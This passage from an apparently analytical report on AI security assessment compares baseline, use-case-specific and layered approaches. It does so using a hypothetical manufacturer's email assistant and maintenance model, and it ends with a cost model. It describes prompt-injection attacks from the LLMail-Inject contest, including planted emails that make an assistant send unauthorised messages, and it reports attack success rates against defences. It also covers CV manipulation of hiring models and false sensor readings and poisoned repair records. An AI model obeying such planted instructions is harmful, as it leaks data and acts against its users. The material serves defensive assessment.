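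The technical studies and the claims data make it likely that a fixed minimum prevents a good deal of ordinary harm, but they do not show that a certificate will cut a firm's risk by 92%. To estimate a certificate's effect, researchers would need to compare similar firms, some of which had to get certificates for reasons unrelated to their own caution.

### Attacks made with AI

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), a post NCSC published in November 2026, is about attackers who use AI agents against organisations of all kinds, not about attacks on AI systems. IBM's figure that one in four malicious breaches is "AI-enabled" also concerns attacks made with AI, mostly impersonation with faked voices or video and malware that uses AI. Neither finding is evidence about prompt injection.

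In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reported NCSC's conclusions about incidents at organisations in several sectors. The incidents involved agent software originally designed for authorised security testing. The agents worked faster than people, searched exhaustively and cost little to run. But NCSC had not seen them exploit any new weaknesses, and it judged that good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

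This strongly supports ordinary controls and makes them more valuable than before. A forgotten key or unprotected interface that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. When launching the NCSC's annual review that month, its head warned that vulnerabilities organisations had tolerated for too long would be discovered on a huge scale, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). An insurer could once hope that nobody would find the unpatched server behind its policy summariser. If an attacker can search every server with almost no effort, that hope is no longer a reason to leave one product out of the common minimum.

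The finding has limits even for ordinary security. NCSC was judging attacks it knew about, and noted that these were noisy and easy to detect, which might change if attackers come to value stealth. "Good practice" also covers more than a short list of compulsory controls, so a firm could hold a Cyber Essentials certificate and still fall short of it. The finding was also based on one autumn's attacks and may not hold for later ones. In December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in the most advanced models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

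### How much carries over to adversarial attacks

An update can remove a flaw from ordinary software, but Musser and colleagues pointed out that correcting a model may require expensive retraining, make the model worse at its normal job, or be impossible. A fix that works on one version of a model may also fail on another that a customer has fine-tuned. The researchers expected organisations to keep using models with known weaknesses and focus on limiting the damage.

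For this reason, the 99% and 69% figures have no equivalent for prompt injection. Such and colleagues could decide whether a control closed a given vulnerability, but a filter for planted instructions only lowers the attack success rate, as the laboratory tests showed. Requiring filters for language models may therefore not be as effective as requiring updates for servers.

Evidence for ordinary controls carries over better when a control doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. In Wang and colleagues' replications, the five models caused no harm when the user had to confirm the agent's actions or when software tracked where data came from and where it was going. Checks for particular text in an action did less well because attackers could rephrase it. An organisation can require confirmation or data tracking in every agent, but it has to decide for each product which actions need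 approval and which data must not be sent out.

Even these controls cannot help much when the attack works through a model's normal output. An applicant can write a CV that fools a hiring model into ranking them first without using a stolen password or an unpatched server, and without the model having any special permissions. Two-step login would protect applicants' personal data but would not affect the ranking. In the formula at the start, *h* would be low for harm to the hiring decision, even if it is high across all reported breaches. The employer would need a control designed for that decision, such as having a recruiter check the highest-ranked applicants against evidence the applicants did not write.

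## The same two systems assessed in three ways

A hypothetical manufacturer uses two AI systems. Its office assistant, built on a supplier's language model, reads employees' email and shared documents, answers questions about them, and can send messages from an employee's account. Its maintenance model estimates how many hours each factory machine will run before it fails. A planner uses these estimates to schedule repairs. The manufacturer trained the maintenance model on its own sensor readings and repair records. A contractor looks after the sensors, which send their readings over the factory's wireless network.

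For a baseline assessment, the company works through ETSI's EN 304 223 for both systems. For a use-case-specific assessment, it answers OWASP's questions separately for each. For a layered assessment, it applies NIST's moderate baseline to both, then adds controls for each system, as NIST's overlays are meant to do. The table shows plausible results, though real assessors could reach different ones.

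| | Baseline | Use-case-specific | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | A central security team, with evidence from each system's developers and operators | A security expert and the people who know each system | The central team for common controls, and an expert for the additions |
| What they ask | Does each system meet every provision? | Who could attack this system, how, and with what result? | Are the common controls in place, and what else does this system need? |
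| Threats they keep | The same list of ordinary and AI-specific threats for both | Both: ordinary threats<br>Assistant: planted instructions, leaks, a poisoned supplier model<br>Maintenance model: false readings, poisoned repair records, tampering with the model | Ordinary threats for both, then the same specific threats as in the use-case-specific assessment |
| Threats they drop | None in advance | Assistant: evasion, model theft<br>Maintenance model: prompt injection, leaks of training data | The same, but the common controls stay |
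| Tests | Security tests and a published set of attacks | Assistant: hostile emails written for this product<br>Maintenance model: altered readings and repair records | Security tests for both, plus the specific tests where the likely harm justifies them |
| What counts as passing | Evidence for every provision that applies | A manager accepts each residual risk | The common controls work, and each system stays within limits set in advance |
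| What they record | Inventory, audit trail, test results, logs | System diagram, assumptions, ranked risks, decisions | A security plan with every addition and departure, and the reasons |
| What triggers reassessment | A new setting or a major update | Any change to the data, users, permissions or known attacks | A significant change to the system, or an assumption that no longer holds |
| Likely oversight | An attack peculiar to one system | A threat that the assessor wrongly drops | A specific threat that nobody adds to the minimum |
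| Likely waste | Work on threats that cannot do harm | Analysing the same ordinary threats twice | Keeping common and specific requirements consistent |

### Testing the assistant

All three approaches list planted instructions, so for the assistant they differ mainly in how the company tests for them and what result it accepts. ETSI requires the company to rerun evaluations on any released model it intends to use, and recommends independent testers with relevant skills. The standard doesn't specify any attacks, so a team with many systems to check would probably choose a published collection of attacks.

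In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) give reasons to distrust that choice. They ran a public contest against a simulated email assistant much like the manufacturer's. Over two phases, 839 people made 461,640 attempts to plant an email that would make the assistant send an unauthorised message. One successful email read like a note from a flustered colleague and promised pizza and beer as thanks.

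Models that did well on older collections of attacks did much worse against these emails. The older attacks had succeeded less than 5% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, but attacks replayed from the contest succeeded 32% of the time. For GPT-5, the rate rose from at most 0.2% on earlier tests of agents to 22.8%. The researchers also had a language model write 500 new attacks using the contestants' techniques. These succeeded 18% of the time against GPT-5.4 mini and 2% against GPT-5.2.

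Testing only the model can also make the assistant look more vulnerable than it is. In the first phase of the contest, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded completely. For an attempt to succeed, the assistant had to retrieve the email, the defences had to miss it, and the model had to send the right text to the right address. A company that measured only how often its model obeyed planted instructions would ignore most of these obstacles.

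The assessor for a single use case could therefore test the whole assistant and measure whether a determined attacker eventually gets through, which is what worries the company. Abdelnabi and colleagues report the share of teams that succeeded. In one scenario, teams had to use an assistant based on GPT-4o mini to extract a profit forecast from another email.

| Defence | Teams that eventually succeeded |
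|---|---|
| Text filter | 60% |
| Second language model that checks for attacks | 32% |
| All the defences together | 17% |

In the second phase, nobody beat the full set of improved defences on GPT-4o mini. The organisers had changed several defences at once, so they could not tell which change helped most.

Strict filters also interrupt work, because ordinary emails often contain instructions. The organisers adjusted their filters to flag fewer than 5% of harmless test emails. If the manufacturer receives 2,000 harmless emails a day, a 5% rate would mean 100 false alarms a day. The manufacturer might prefer a weaker filter and a rule that employees must approve every message to an outside address.

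The two systems also need different pass marks. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, points out that success rates for attacks with different goals cannot be compared directly. A 5% limit on attack success for both systems would treat a stolen forecast and a missed machine failure as the same kind of result.

A common list can still include points that a busy team would overlook. For example, ETSI requires developers to manage the risk from functions a system doesn't need. If the assistant needs to handle only text but its model can also read images, an attacker might hide instructions in a picture.

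The layered approach currently helps less with the assistant than with the maintenance model. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes generative AI as creating content from prompts, and agents as making decisions and acting with limited human supervision. The assistant fits both descriptions, so the company would probably need two overlays. NIST has published an outline only for predictive AI, so the company would have to write the assistant's additional controls itself.

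### Finding the threats to the maintenance model

The company can safely drop prompt injection for the maintenance model, which takes only numbers as input. Evasion is easier to misjudge, because OWASP raises it for models that classify things, such as spam filters, and the maintenance model estimates remaining hours. An assessor who took OWASP's question literally would drop evasion. That could also remove model theft from the list, since OWASP raises theft when a company's own model is either valuable property or open to evasion.

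In *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things*, Mode, Calyam and Hoque (2019) show why the literal answer would be a mistake. They trained three kinds of model on NASA's simulated data to predict the remaining life of aircraft engines, then altered the readings from three of the 21 sensors while keeping them within the sensors' normal limits. When the attack continued until the engine failed, the typical error rose from about 5 to 44 flight hours in the most resistant model and from 7.5 to 139 in the least resistant.

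In one example, the engine's predicted life jumped while the engine was wearing out, which could lead a planner to postpone an urgent repair. An attack that lasted 20 hours distorted the predictions for more than 45 hours.

To do this, an attacker needs access to the sensors, the network that carries their readings, or the software that processes them. At the manufacturer, ordinary network controls could keep out a stranger with a radio but not the contractor who services the sensors. A baseline team could secure the network and never ask about the contractor. An assessor who asks who can alter a reading should find both routes, unless they have already dismissed the sensors as "internal".

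A wrong prediction may not lead to a wrong repair, because the planner may notice that a worn machine suddenly looks new. *ConfGuard* (2026), a paper on maintenance agents, reports that no known earlier study traced such an attack through an agent to the maintenance decision. The likely harm at the manufacturer is therefore harder to estimate than the model's error.

The manufacturer could test for poisoning by copying the design of *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026). In that study, the attacker contaminates the training data by an amount equal to at most 10% of the clean set, while the data used for checking stays clean. The manufacturer could corrupt a similar share of its repair records, retrain a copy of the model and count the failures the copy misses.

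ETSI recommends that threat modelling also cover model inversion and membership inference, which matter little for vibration readings. Discussing these attacks might waste an hour, but adding noise to the training data to prevent them could make the predictions less accurate.

Under NIST's outline, organisations should not deploy a model until it meets quality metrics they have defined, which can include resilience to known attacks. In the layered assessment, the manufacturer might therefore require estimates to stay within 20 hours of the truth when someone alters three sensors. Even the most resistant model in the engine study would fail that test, so the company would have to improve the model, protect the sensors better or have the planner confirm the estimates by inspection.

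### The work of assessing and reassessing

In *Threat modeling*, Yskout, Heyman and colleagues (2020) give some of the few figures on the effort individual assessment takes. They examined 20 projects that the security firm Toreon carried out between 2014 and 2019. Each project took about 69 hours of threat-modelling experts' time on average (standard deviation 32) and typically involved around ten people, including business owners, developers and the experts. At an invented rate of £100 an hour, expert time for the manufacturer's two systems would cost £13,800. The projects predate today's AI assistants, so the figure is only a rough guide.

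Keeping an assessment current can take as much work as producing it. Yskout and colleagues found that repeating the whole process is often the only practical way to revise a threat model. They recommend recording the assumptions and reasoning so the next team does not have to reconstruct them.

The maintenance model will change often because the company retrains it on new repair records. ETSI requires the company to repeat its checks on data when it revises a model through continuous learning, even if the revision is too small to count as a major update. NIST also warns that minor configuration changes can significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour, and includes software libraries and the data pipeline in the analysis of changes.

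A change outside the system is easier to miss. If a new contractor takes over the sensors, nothing changes in the model, its settings or its data format. The use-case-specific record might include the assumption "only our long-standing contractor can reach the sensors", but the company still has to make someone responsible for noticing when that stops being true.

### When controls for all are cheaper

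A simple model can compare the cost of giving every system the same controls with the cost of assessing each system first. It uses six quantities:

- *c* is the cost of controls for one system.
- *a* is the cost of assessing one system.
- *p* is the share of systems truly at risk.
- *L* is the loss from an at-risk system without controls.
- *r* is the share of that loss that controls remove.
- *m* is the chance that an assessment misses a real risk.

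Assume that assessors never raise a false alarm, so they give controls only to systems truly at risk.

If every system gets controls, the company pays *c* for each one. At-risk systems still lose the part that controls cannot remove, (1 − *r*)*L*. The average cost per system is

*c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*

If the company assesses each system, it pays *a* every time. Assessors recognise a share *p*(1 − *m*) of all systems as at risk, and each of these costs *c* to protect and still loses (1 − *r*)*L*. They overlook a share *pm*, and each of those loses the full *L*. The average cost is

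*a* + *p*(1 − *m*)[*c* + (1 − *r*)*L*] + *pmL*

Every at-risk system loses at least (1 − *r*)*L* under either policy, and an overlooked one loses a further *rL*. The cost of assessment can therefore be rewritten as

*a* + *p*(1 − *m*)*c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* + *mrpL*

The term *p*(1 − *r*)*L* appears in the cost of both policies, so it cancels. Controls for all are cheaper when

*c* < *a* + *p*(1 − *m*)*c* + *mrpL*

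Moving the terms with *c* to the left gives

*c*[1 − *p*(1 − *m*)] < *a* + *mrpL*

The left side is the extra money spent on controls when every system gets them. The right side is the cost of assessment plus the avoidable losses from risks the assessment misses. This is the earlier rule for placing a control in the common layer, except that *L* now includes losses the controls cannot prevent.

Suppose *c* = 10, *a* = 4, *p* = 0.3, *L* = 100 and *r* = 0.7, with all costs in thousands of pounds a year.

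| Average cost per system | Controls for all | Assessment, *m* = 0.2 | Assessment, *m* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Controls | 10 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Remaining loss in protected systems | 9 | 7.2 | 8.1 |
| Loss in overlooked systems | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 19.6 | 17.8 |

Controls for all are slightly cheaper if assessors miss one real risk in five, but individual assessment is cheaper if they miss one in ten. The two policies cost the same when *m* is one in six. A company would need a very good record of its assessors' mistakes to know which policy was cheaper.

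Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether to test a patient before treatment. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* lists three options: treat without testing, test first, or do neither. A test has a cost, and *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* argues that doctors should not use one if the result cannot change their decision. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* credits Pauker and Kassirer with defining the two probabilities of disease between which testing is worthwhile.

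The cost model gives the same limits. Doing nothing costs *pL*. With the figures above and *m* = 0.2, doing nothing is cheapest if *p* is below about 8%, controls for all are cheapest if it is above about 27%, and assessing first is cheapest between those limits. With *m* = 0.1, the limits are about 7% and 38%. The example's *p* of 30% lies between the two upper limits, so the better policy changes with *m*.

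The company can also roughly estimate *p* for each type of system before a full assessment. An assistant that reads strangers' emails and can send messages is very likely to be at risk, so the company should assess it only to choose the right protection, not to find out whether it needs any. The company knows less about the risk to the maintenance model, so an assessment is more likely to change its decision about whether to protect that model.

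### What the cost model leaves out

**False alarms.** If assessors give needless controls to a share *f* of the safe systems, assessment costs a further (1 − *p*)*fc*. In the example with *m* = 0.1, this cancels the savings once *f* exceeds about 17%. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) gives some support for assuming that *f* is low. Two industry teams documented 27 and 13 threats, and the researchers judged none of them incorrect, but they set aside 15 of the 27 because the team gave too little information. A genuine threat may also be too minor to justify the controls.

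The miss rate *m*, the rate at which assessors overlook at-risk systems, is uncertain. In Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen's *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, 57 students analysed a publishing system and left many threats undetected. Professionals may do better. Overlooking a threat also differs from overlooking an at-risk system, because an assessor could miss several attacks on the assistant and still see that it needs strong protection.

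**Repeated assessment.** If a change forces the company to assess every system twice in a year, *a* rises from 4 to 8. With *m* = 0.1, the total becomes 21.8, which is more than the total of 19 when every system gets the controls.

The model uses the same *r* for both policies, but an assessor who understands the assistant might choose message approval over a general filter and prevent more of the loss. If *r* rises to 0.8 for the systems that assessors recognise, the cost of individual assessment at *m* = 0.2 falls from 19.6 to 17.2, which makes it the cheaper policy even with the higher miss rate.

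**Correlated failures.** The model compares only average costs. If several assessments depend on the same mistaken assumption, the company could suffer several losses in one year and might not survive them.

Common controls can fail together too, for instance if attackers learn to get past a filter that every system uses. An attack can also work on more than one model. *ConfGuard* cites a study by Basak and colleagues in which altered sensor readings transferred between models that predict the remaining life of engines.

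**Controls that differ in price.** The model has a single package of controls, but the layered approach depends on splitting it. Suppose £2,000 of the £10,000 buys basic controls that remove 40% of the loss, and the other £8,000 buys specialised controls that remove a further 30%. The company could give every system the basic controls, then assess each one to decide whether it also needs the specialised controls.

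At *m* = 0.2, the basic controls cost 2 per system, assessment costs 4, and specialised controls for the systems that assessors recognise cost an average of 1.9. The remaining losses average 10.8, bringing the total to about 18.7, which is less than either controls for all (19) or individual assessment for the whole package (19.6). At *m* = 0.1, the layered total falls to about 18.1, but individual assessment for the whole package is slightly cheaper, at 17.8.
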